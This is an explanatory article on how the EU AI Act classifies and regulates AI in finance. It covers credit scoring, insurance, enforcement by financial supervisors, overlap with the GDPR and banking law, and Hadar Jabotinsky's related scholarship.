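# Hadar Jabotinsky and the EU AI Act's rules for finance

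## Hadar Jabotinsky and the AI Act's risk categories

Hadar Jabotinsky is an Israeli scholar of law and economics who works on financial regulation and new technology. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and covers every industry, including finance. It takes a risk-based approach, in which legal duties increase with the risk that the law assigns to a use of AI. For example, software that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay is subject to much stricter rules than software that filters a bank's spam.

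### Career and writings

Jabotinsky earned her doctorate in the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, a program based in Hamburg, Bologna and Rotterdam. According to Hebrew University's profile *Hadar Jabotinsky*, her dissertation dealt with the structure of financial supervision, or how a state divides the oversight of banks, insurers and securities markets. A state can give all oversight to a single authority, create one authority per industry, or split the work by goal, with one body overseeing solvency and another overseeing how firms treat customers.

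Before her doctorate, Jabotinsky was chief legal advisor, board secretary and compliance officer at Euro-Trade Bank, headed the regulation section at Bank Leumi, and was legal advisor and compliance officer at HSBC's Israeli branch. By 2023 she was leading the Hadar Jabotinsky Center for Interdisciplinary Research of Financial Markets, Crises and Technology, teaching at four Israeli institutions, and advising firms and governments on regulation. Her biography in the Hebrew University Fintech Center's *Anti-Money Laundering in Fintech* lists AI, blockchain, cryptocurrencies and drones among her research subjects, though her talk at that conference was about crypto startups.

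Her articles on AI mostly concern writing and the courts. In *Co-Authoring with an AI?*, Jabotinsky and Sarel (2024) questioned ChatGPT, within days of its release, about the ethics of AI-written scholarship and had it turn the answers into an article. They later did a similar exercise with Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also compared publishers' rules on AI text and found that law reviews had none. In *Can ChatGPT and the Like Be Your Co-Authors?*, Jabotinsky and Lavi (2024) argued that authors should have a duty to disclose an AI system's help.

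Jabotinsky and Lavi (2025) take a firmer line in *AI in the Courtroom*. They accept that AI can make legal services cheaper and widen access to justice, but conclude that society should reject some uses outright, including replacing litigators and judges. One reason they give is that decisions based solely on past statistics hold back the development of the law. They also argue that automated judgment damages the legitimacy of courts and treats the people before them as means rather than ends.

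Searches in English and Hebrew found no article, talk or interview in which Jabotinsky discusses the AI Act, so no critique of it can fairly be attributed to her. The courtroom article comes closest. Its abstract mentions a review of "regulatory initiatives already implemented" for AI but names no particular law. The program of the University of Haifa's *Financial Regulation and Technology in an Era of Uncertainty* (2025) apparently lists her on a panel about financial crime, not the one about AI in finance.

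### How the Act classifies a system

The Act classifies an AI system mainly by its purpose. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. A bank that uses a scoring model is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it built the model and put it into service under its own name.

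Article 5 bans some practices altogether, including AI that manipulates people into harmful choices, AI that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and systems that infer emotions at work or in school. A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, somebody has to estimate that likelihood. There are also exceptions, such as allowing employers to use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

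An AI system that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be high-risk, which means the Act allows it only if it meets set requirements. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law already requires an outside body to check the product before sale. This rule will seldom apply to banks.

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, under essential services. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee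 it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

Article 6(3) then offers a way out. A provider may treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act describes four situations in which this can be so:

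- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or swaying the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgment itself and must document it before the system goes on the market.

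The exemption doesn't cover an Annex III system that profiles people, which is always high-risk, however minor its role. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behavior. So software that rates applicants using their bank statements can't escape the high-risk rules, though software that only converts scanned statements into a standard format might.

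Through its service desk for the Act, the European Commission considers how the exemption applies to a harder example, a tool for judges who handle many similar cases. The tool extracts the facts from each claim, groups the claims by pattern, searches earlier decisions for similar cases, and suggests passages for the final ruling. Some of these functions look like preparation when taken alone, but the Commission classes the tool as high-risk because the functions must be assessed together and their joint output may materially influence the ruling. A provider therefore can't count on avoiding the rules by describing each of its product's functions separately.

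*Recital 61*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the legislators' reasons for listing tools that assist judges, including bias, error, opacity and the right to a fair trial. It also leaves the final decision to humans. The Act therefore permits these tools subject to conditions, whereas Jabotinsky and Lavi reject a different proposal, to replace judges.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply across the other categories. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. A bank's customer chatbot would usually fall under the first of these duties even if no other part of the Act applied to it. Popular summaries often treat systems with these duties as a separate "limited risk" tier between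 high and minimal. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels (unacceptable, high and minimal), which fits the text better because Article 50 can also apply to high-risk systems.

Everything else is minimal-risk. For these systems the Act merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties, including evaluations and incident reports, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Here the phrase means large-scale harm from very capable models, not the danger that trouble in some firms or markets spreads through the financial system. If a company builds a credit-scoring tool on such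 a model, the tool must still be checked against Articles 5, 6 and 50 like any other.

### Which duties apply now

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. Under the original timetable, according to the New York State Bar Association's *The Impact of the EU AI Act*, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on August 2, 2026, the Act's general date of application. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI that moved the dates for high-risk systems, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation.

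| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | February 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency under Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | general date unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

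In December 2026, the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties apply, but the high-risk requirements do not. A lender with an AI scoring system has about a year before the Act's main duties apply to it. Credit scoring remains on the high-risk list despite the postponement. *Artificial intelligence in the EU financial sector*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, describes the amendments as a recalibration that leaves the risk structure intact.

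Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law at LUMSA University, criticized the delay while the amendments were still a proposal. She wrote in *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, that changing core provisions just months before they applied would weaken trust in the whole framework. Firms that had prepared early for August 2026 had some reason to share her concern.

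### The missing method for measuring risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but nobody has published a calculation that uses this definition to produce the Act's categories. Gasiola and colleagues trace the documents from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines and find no specific methodology for working out risk. The legislators decided in advance which uses were dangerous and listed them in Article 5 and Annex III.

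In an invented example, one system wrongly delays a small refund for one customer in ten, and another wrongly closes the only bank account of one customer in 100,000. If the delay counts as 1 unit of harm and the lost account as 10,000, multiplying probability by severity gives both systems a score of 0.1, so they are equally risky. But the second system is far worse if they are ranked by severity first. Both methods "combine" probability and severity, and the Act's definition does not specify which to use. A more serious problem is that the figure of 10,000 is arbitrary. Money and injuries have conventional measures, but the Act also protects dignity, privacy and non-discrimination, which have no accepted unit.

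Gasiola and colleagues, who don't consider measurement hopeless, read the Act's categories as the result of two rounds of balancing. Legislators first weigh a system's potential harm to fundamental rights against its legitimate purpose to determine the risk expected without regulation. They then weigh the benefit of reducing that risk against the burden of regulation on providers, deployers and regulators, and choose a ban, a set of requirements or no intervention. The medical exception for emotion recognition at work illustrates the first step, because the medical purpose justifies an equally deep intrusion. Gasiola and colleagues think this structure implies a severity-first approach. They also acknowledge that the choice of method is political, which seems right, since any method needs someone to decide how bad each harm is.

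Critics have faulted the resulting lists as both too broad and too narrow. In a study covered by Biometric Update's 2024 article *EU AI Act should revise its risk-based approach*, the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that important provisions are not truly risk-based and could lead to over-regulation and needless compliance costs. Rangone worries more about what the lists miss. She notes that legislators conceived the categories before generative AI, and that a model that can do many things fits badly into a scheme that sorts systems by fixed uses. Both complaints could be right about different parts of the lists, but they are hard to test without a published method, because there is no common scale for comparing listed uses with unlisted ones.

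Defenders of fixed lists have a good answer to part of this, because a list gives legal certainty. A bank can look up credit scoring in Annex III and see how the Act classifies it, without hiring anyone to estimate the probability of discrimination. If the category depended on a calculation, each provider would have a reason to pick assumptions that produced a low risk estimate. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and expect it wherever the law leaves the method, or its application, to providers and deployers.

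The Act does leave some judgments about risk to providers. A provider that invokes the Article 6(3) exemption decides for itself whether its system poses a significant risk, and under Article 9 the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. There is no official scale for either judgment. The Act's high-risk list gives certainty for systems that profile people, which can't use the exemption and include much of what lenders would want to do with AI. It gives less certainty for tools that support a decision. Rangone objected to the Commission's proposal to drop the registration requirement for exempt systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, because such systems can still shape outcomes, for example by selecting which taxpayers look risky.

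The other half of the defense is that the lists can change. Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses in Annex III when a new use poses a risk equal to or greater than that of the uses already there. The criteria for this comparison include how widely people use the system, how much they depend on its output and whether they can reverse the harm. Ebers criticizes the Act but thinks it contains enough tools to be applied in a genuinely risk-based way. However, Article 7 doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission has to compare risks without the scale that critics say is missing. The Commission can also add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding a dangerous use outside them would require new legislation from the Parliament and the Council, which took about seven months to adopt the 2026 amendments after the Commission proposed them.

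## Credit scoring and the financial uses the Act leaves out

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has two financial entries. Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance for natural persons. Other uses of AI in finance are high-risk only if they fall under one of the list's general entries, as software for hiring bank staff does.

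### Why the list covers credit and insurance

Credit scoring was the only financial use that the Commission's 2021 proposal listed as high-risk. Mazzini, who worked on the Act at the Commission, and Bagni explain this choice in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (2023) by sorting financial AI into three groups. The first group controls access to a service, such as a loan or health insurance, and can directly affect rights such as housing or health. The second personalizes a service, such as investment advice, and profiles customers but doesn't normally decide whether someone gets an essential service. The third, which includes high-frequency trading, stress tests and capital calculations, concerns purely economic interests. The Commission chose credit scoring from the first group.

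Recital 58 in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reasons for the credit entry. A score can determine whether a person gets money, housing, electricity or a phone contract. The legislators were also worried about discrimination. If a bank used to turn down most applicants from one district, its records contain few repaid loans from there, and a model trained on them may treat the district itself as a bad sign.

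Parliament and the Council both added life and health insurance, although EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, had argued against it. The final wording of point 5(c) follows the Council's. Parliament also wanted to delete an exemption for small firms that build a scoring system for their own use and to add the exception for fraud detection, and the adopted text includes both changes.

### What counts as a credit score

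The Act defines neither creditworthiness nor a credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score as a number, ranking or label that represents it. A system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score is high-risk. This includes a credit agency's system that produces scores for someone else, such as a landlord.

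The guidelines exclude systems that only set interest rates, even if they use data from a credit assessment, but include systems that assess the borrower and set the rate in a single process. The guidelines also exclude systems used for marketing, help with application forms, complaint handling, valuing collateral and monitoring loans after the bank has granted them.

More surprisingly, the high-risk category also excludes scoring for services that the Commission considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards, travel loans and borrowing against securities. The limit to essential services comes from Recital 58 and the heading above point 5(b) in Annex III. Point 5(b) itself doesn't mention it. It is hard to see why a biased refusal should matter less when the loan is for a holiday, but the practical effect may be small, because a provider has to show that its system is solely for non-essential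 services, and a system for both kinds is high-risk.

The Commission reads point 5(c) more broadly, to include accident, sickness and long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and policies that pay off a loan if the borrower dies. Car and home insurance fall outside it, as does claims handling, although wrongly refusing to pay for an operation can hurt a patient more than a slightly higher premium. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, so a fraud-detection feature is excluded only if it is a distinct system.

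These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a starting point anyway, and reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Why a scoring model rarely escapes

A consumer credit model can't normally qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, because predicting from personal data whether an applicant will repay is profiling. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change this, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status.

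### What the provider and the deployer must do

From December 2027, the provider of a new credit-scoring system must meet the general high-risk requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. It must also:

- give deployers instructions for using the system;
- make the system accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks;
- run a quality management system and check the system's conformity before sale or first use;
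- monitor the system afterwards and report serious incidents.

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes risk management as a continuous process with regular reviews, so a single test before launch is not enough. For credit scoring, the provider does the conformity check without an outside body.

The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the deployer must also tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them.

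Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that the same duty applies to every deployer of a system under points 5(b) and 5(c), which includes private lenders and insurers. Most other private companies, such as an employer using a high-risk hiring tool, don't have this duty. A bank with a scoring model must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the model, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. Taylor Wessing also lists fraud detection among the uses that need this assessment, which seems to be a mistake, since point 5(b) excludes it.

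According to the guidelines, a scoring model that a financial institution puts into service before the high-risk rules start to apply doesn't have to comply with them unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for years without meeting these requirements.

### One bank, five uses

Suppose that a single bank uses a separate AI system for each of five tasks.

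| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a consumer loan | Yes | Point 5(b); profiling rules out the Article 6(3) exemption |
| Scoring a loan to a company | No | Point 5(b) covers only natural persons |
| Detecting fraud | No | Exception in point 5(b) |
| Calculating capital requirements | No | Outside point 5(b), as Recital 58 confirms |
| Trading securities | No | No entry in Annex III |

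The company loan stays outside the Act's credit-scoring category even if the bank also checks the finances of an owner who backs the loan, because the Commission regards the company as the main beneficiary. Sole traders are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a self-employed carpenter is a natural person even when borrowing for the business. But the Commission also says that a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data doesn't evaluate a natural person. The distinction is thin, since the carpenter has no separate company and a refusal affects the same person either way.

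The exception for fraud detection applies only if the system's main purpose is to find fraud. The bank may then use the result in its credit assessment. The exception doesn't cover checks for money laundering, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that these are often outside point 5(b) anyway because they don't usually assess creditworthiness.

Capital requirements cause the most difficulty. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, which helps determine how much capital it must hold. EU banking law also has a "use test", which requires these ratings to play an essential role in approving credit. This leads banks to use the same ratings for capital and lending, and the AI Act classifies a system that does both as high-risk. Mazzini and Bagni report that the European Banking Authority foresaw this indirect effect and warned against inconsistent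 rules.

The Commission looks at whether the bank has one system or two. If a capital model feeds a separate scoring model, only the scoring model is high-risk. Yet the Commission's rule about joint outputs, which made the judges' tool high-risk, seems to cover the same arrangement. The Commission leaves the boundary to case-by-case assessment. DLA Piper welcomes the clarifications but doubts that they will resolve many of the sector's problems.

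With a simple statistical model, the first question is whether it is AI at all. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A table that gives ten points for a steady job because a manager decided so probably doesn't do this. Logistic regression, an old method that learns the weight of each factor from past loans, is harder to classify. The definition names no techniques and sets no minimum complexity. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same applicant on the same facts while only one of them has duties under the Act.

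### Does the Act miss harm to the financial system?

Four of the bank's five systems are not high-risk under the Act, including those for capital and trading, where a mistake could spread to other firms. Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024), in *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this omission is serious. They were writing about the 2021 proposal and followed events only up to February 2023, so each step of their argument needs checking against the law as adopted.

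They begin with how AI could make financial crises more likely or worse. Many banks depend on a few technology companies, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt all of them at once. Banks that use similar models and data may also make the same mistakes at the same time. A model's decisions can also change the data it later learns from.

For example, if ten banks use similar models that all downgrade restaurant companies in the same month, the banks might stop lending and some healthy restaurants might go bankrupt. The new defaults would then appear to confirm the downgrade. Keller and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2007–2009 crisis, when international capital standards relied heavily on rating agencies whose models misjudged risk. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure its size, and they acknowledge that research on such feedback loops is at an early stage.

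Keller and colleagues then argue that the Act's concept of "high risk" doesn't cover this kind of harm. Under the proposal, risk depended on whether a system threatened the health, safety or fundamental rights of individuals. The number of people a system could harm was also a factor, but they argue that this number doesn't capture contagion, in which one firm's loss causes the next firm's.

The adopted text still supports this point. Its statement of purpose mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but not financial stability. Annex III now lists insurance, but because of its effects on individual customers. It also covers some shared systems, such as electricity and water supply, but doesn't name banks, exchanges or payment systems. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so it can't easily fill the gap.

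Their analysis predates the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties could help if many banks built their tools on the same model, but whether they apply depends on what the model can do, not on how many banks rely on it.

The Act is supposed to cover only risks that existing rules miss and that are serious enough to justify the burden. Keller and colleagues then consider whether either condition could excuse the omission. They quickly dismiss the argument that the risk isn't serious enough, because financial stability is widely accepted as a leading goal of regulation, and it would be odd to treat it as less important than bias in credit scoring.

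The first excuse for leaving financial stability out of the AI Act, that other laws already deal with it, is the stronger one. Prudential regulation is already meant to keep banks solvent and markets stable, and supervisors have capital rules, stress tests and detailed knowledge of the firms. MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, also has rules for algorithmic trading.

Keller and colleagues answer that those laws don't yet deal with the dangers that AI adds. They say technology suppliers often fall outside the reach of financial supervisors, who also lack complete data on how much banks depend on these suppliers. They also cite the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, which called for further work on systemic cyber risk. Their answer has been somewhat weaker since January 2025, when the EU's Digital Operational Resilience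 Act began to apply and let supervisors oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. That law addresses dependence on a few suppliers more directly than the danger that many banks' models will make the same mistake.

Even so, the broader definition of "high risk" that Keller and colleagues recommend might not help much. The Act's requirements apply to one system at a time. Each of the ten banks' models could be accurate, well documented and properly supervised, and the danger would remain because they all react alike. Keller and colleagues also warn that uniform requirements could lead developers to build similar products, which would add to systemic risk. Extending them to more financial models could make that problem worse.

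They also concede that the Act may have been the wrong instrument. Their other proposal is to give stronger tools to the authorities that oversee the financial system as a whole. This is more convincing, because those authorities can compare banks and test how the banks' models would react to the same shock. Keller and colleagues suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which already require stress tests and circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

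## Overlap with financial regulation and alternative designs

EU law required banks to control their models, manage risk, document their procedures and answer to a supervisor long before the AI Act. These requirements apply whether a loan officer or a program decides who gets credit. Legislators therefore had to fit the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, with existing rules that required some of the same work.

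### What a bank can reuse

In *Recital 158*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the EU's legislators explain how the AI Act fits with financial regulation. A bank that builds a scoring model can use procedures that banking law already requires to manage the model's risks, monitor it after launch and keep its documentation. It still has to do this work, but it doesn't need a second set of files. The recital also provides for partial exemptions from the provider's duty to run a quality management system and the deployer's duty to monitor the system. The same applies to insurers, insurance intermediaries and other financial firms with similar governance rules.

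The exemption for quality management is limited. Under Article 17, a bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance counts as having a quality management system, except for the parts on managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it after launch and reporting serious incidents. The requirements for the model itself, such as good training data, accuracy, logs and a design that people can oversee, still apply. So do the conformity check, the notice to applicants and the assessment of the model's impact on fundamental rights.

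These duties are worth keeping because the Act protects applicants from being wronged, whereas prudential regulation mainly protects banks from losses. A model that turns down too many reliable borrowers from a poor district may produce very few losses. It could therefore pass a review of the bank's solvency, and only a check for discrimination would find the problem.

Financial regulators are also adding to the overlap. In July 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) added a chapter on machine learning to its guide for the models that banks use to calculate minimum capital, according to Financial Investigator's *The EU AI Act is here, what's next?* (2026). However, Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. A bank that hasn't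 done this can't meet the Act's data requirements by pointing to its current procedures.

The 2026 amendments did little to reduce the duplication for banks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where a manufacturer can skip one of the Act's requirements because product law already gives equal protection. This exemption applies to high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. Credit scoring is high-risk under Annex III, so lenders get no such relief, however similar the banking rule is.

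### Why financial supervisors enforce the Act

Article 74(6) normally gives enforcement of the high-risk rules against a financial institution to the national authority that already supervises it. According to the recital, this is for consistency, since the supervisor can check a scoring model as part of its regular work on the bank. The European Commission's *Article 74* shows that the supervisor gets full access to the documentation and the training and testing data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess the system and other tests have proved insufficient.

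The arrangement covers only systems with a direct connection to financial services. A bank's credit model qualifies, but its software for screening job applicants probably doesn't. A member state may also choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. The recital refers to the supervisors under separate laws on banking, insurance, mortgages and consumer credit, and in some countries these supervisors are different bodies. Who enforces the Act therefore depends partly on how a state organizes financial supervision, the subject of Jabotinsky's dissertation.

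The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks directly, but Article 74 doesn't make it an enforcer of the Act. National authorities should send the ECB, without delay, any findings that may matter for its prudential work.

Passador and Bravi (2025), in *AI Meets Financial Regulation*, expect some friction between the ECB and the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI. The AI Office focuses mainly on fundamental rights, transparency and non-discrimination, while the ECB focuses on sound banks and financial stability. If a widely used model had a flaw, for instance, the AI Office might want it made public while the ECB preferred to keep it confidential until banks had replaced the model. Passador and Bravi think that different priorities can produce balanced rules, but only if the two bodies have clearly separate roles and exchange information.

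The amendments have since settled part of this question. They give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except for financial institutions' own systems where Article 74(6) applies. The AI Office can still become involved when a bank buys its tool from an AI company. The table shows how the work is divided for credit scoring if a member state follows the default rule.

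| Firm | Role under the Act | Who enforces the Act against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with its own scoring model | Provider and deployer | National financial supervisor |
| Bank that buys a score | Deployer | National financial supervisor |
| Credit agency outside EU financial services law | Provider | Another national authority |
| AI company selling a scoring tool built on its own general-purpose model | Provider | AI Office |

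A single refused loan can involve two authorities under the AI Act alone. Langenbucher foresaw this in *A European regulation of credit scoring*, when the Act was still a draft. She argued that banking supervisors would write guidance for banks, while credit agencies would answer to general AI authorities that also dealt with medical devices and self-driving cars. She expected their standards to differ significantly, creating legal uncertainty and making consumer protection harder to enforce. The adopted Article 74 keeps this division, but her prediction about standards can't be tested until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

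### One loan application under three laws

Suppose Marta applies online for a €10,000 loan to replace her heating. The bank buys a score from a credit agency and automatically refuses anyone who scores below a fixed number. The AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and consumer credit law all cover this process, and some of the duties begin before she applies.

The agency has to check its model for bias. To test whether the model treats an ethnic minority unfairly, it may need to know which borrowers belong to that minority, and the GDPR generally forbids processing such data. The two laws come closest to contradicting each other here. Article 4a, which the amendments added, allows the agency to use sensitive data if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The agency must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has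 corrected the bias. The bank may run its own test on similar terms but doesn't have to. Because neither may pass the sensitive data to the other, they can't simply pool their records to find out where the bias arises.

Under the Act, the bank must also assess how its scoring affects fundamental rights, and it will often need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The two assessments overlap. For example, both describe what the system does and whom it affects. The bank can now refer to relevant parts of one assessment in the other. It still has to consider harms that have little to do with privacy, such as losing access to heating.

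Data protection law creates the greatest difficulty when the agency calculates Marta's score. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued that this rule didn't apply to it because the lender makes the decision. NYU's *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring* explains that the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2023, in case C-634/21. Producing and passing on a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for whether the customer gets the contract.

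The judgment closes a loophole. If Article 22 bound only the bank, Marta would have to ask the bank for an explanation, even though it may not know how the score works. The agency does know, but could say that it had made no decision.

But the agency now needs one of the grounds on which Article 22 permits an automated decision: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract with that person, or a law that authorizes the decision. None fits the agency easily. Marta's contract would be with the bank, and her consent is hardly free if refusing it means not getting the loan. In September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating one complainant's scores and passing them on for automated decisions without that person's consent. The same reasoning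 could apply to many other people.

The bank could instead have an employee review each application. If the employee considers the case on its merits and can depart from the score, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If the employee approves every automatic refusal, Article 22 still applies. Under the AI Act, the model is high-risk either way and needs competent staff to oversee it, so the same employee can review applications and oversee the model.

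If the bank refuses Marta's application, she can ask why. The GDPR gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and PwC Legal advises firms that rely on credit agencies' scores to tell consumers how the scores influence the outcome. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also lets her ask the bank for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a human review. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Here the duties are fairly compatible, so the bank should be able to write one explanation that satisfies all three laws.

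### Do the regimes conflict?

In *Unfit for purpose?*, Arnal (2025) argues that the GDPR and the AI Act impose overlapping and "at times conflicting" requirements on lenders. Arnal is a board member of the Bank of Spain and a research fellow at the think tank CEPS. She considers it risky for lenders to rely on consent or contractual necessity after the SCHUFA judgment. She also objects that the Act's definition of an AI system is unclear, so authorities in different countries, or even in the same country, could disagree about whether the high-risk rules cover well-established statistical models.

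The European Banking Authority (EBA) appears to contradict Jabotinsky. In November 2025 it published a comparison of the Act's high-risk duties with existing rules for banks and payment firms and found "no significant contradictions," according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes*. It described the Act as complementary to those rules. According to Linklaters, the EBA also wrote to the Commission explaining how financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act.

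The EBA's finding doesn't refute Arnal, because the EBA looked at financial legislation, while the most serious problem Arnal identifies comes from the GDPR. Even without contradictions, a bank may have to do a good deal of additional work to comply with both regimes. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* makes a related point about the number of regulators involved, each independent of the others.

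Still, "conflict" is a strong word for most of what Arnal describes, because two laws strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. A bank can comply with the Act and still lack a legal ground under the GDPR for its automated decisions, but the Act doesn't require it to make such decisions. The amended Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from specific exceptions such as the one for bias testing. The practical problem for a lender is that complying with the Act doesn't guarantee that its scoring is lawful.

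Guidance could solve some of this. The Commission has planned joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the Act and data protection law interact, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Guidelines can explain, for example, what counts as genuine human review, but they can't create a new legal ground for automated scoring.

### Repairing the rules for credit scores

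Arnal therefore proposes a legal basis specific to credit scoring. Article 22 already permits automated decisions that EU or national law authorizes, as long as that law protects the person's rights. Legislators could use this to allow scoring under set conditions, such as limits on the data and a right to human review of the result. Lenders would no longer depend on doubtful consent, and every applicant would get the same protection. But applicants could no longer prevent automated scoring by withholding consent, so their protection would depend heavily on how strict the conditions were. Arnal also calls for early guidance on which statistical models count as AI and for practical coordination between data protection and AI authorities.

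Langenbucher would address the division between banks and credit agencies by regulating the agencies themselves. If they had their own financial rules and supervisor, the same standards could apply to a score from its calculation to its use in a loan decision. This would address the problem more directly than coordination between authorities. It would also require a new supervisory regime for firms that neither take deposits nor lend, and whose scores go to landlords and phone companies as well as banks.

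The European Parliament sees less need for new law. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance on November 25, 2025. Parliament considers existing financial legislation, together with the AI Act, "largely sufficient" for current uses (European Parliament, 2026). It wants authorities to coordinate and member states to avoid adding their own requirements. This position is reasonable for lending, where the two regimes already overlap substantially, but harder to defend for investment services, where most AI systems are outside the Act's high-risk rules.

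### Investment advice and trading

In *Why Europe Needs a 'MiFID III' for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues start from the point that clients bear the financial risk in investment services, unlike in lending. A bank that lends too freely because of a faulty model loses its own money, so it has a reason to correct the model. If an automated adviser puts a retiree's savings into volatile shares, the retiree bears any loss and the firm may still collect its fee.

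MiFID II requires investment advice to suit the client's goals and tolerance for risk. However, it regulates the result and has no binding rules on how a firm should design an AI model, check its data or make its recommendations traceable. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) encourages firms to understand and document their algorithms, but its guidelines aren't binding. A supervisor may therefore be able to show that a recommendation was unsuitable but not find out why the model made it or how many other clients received the same bad advice.

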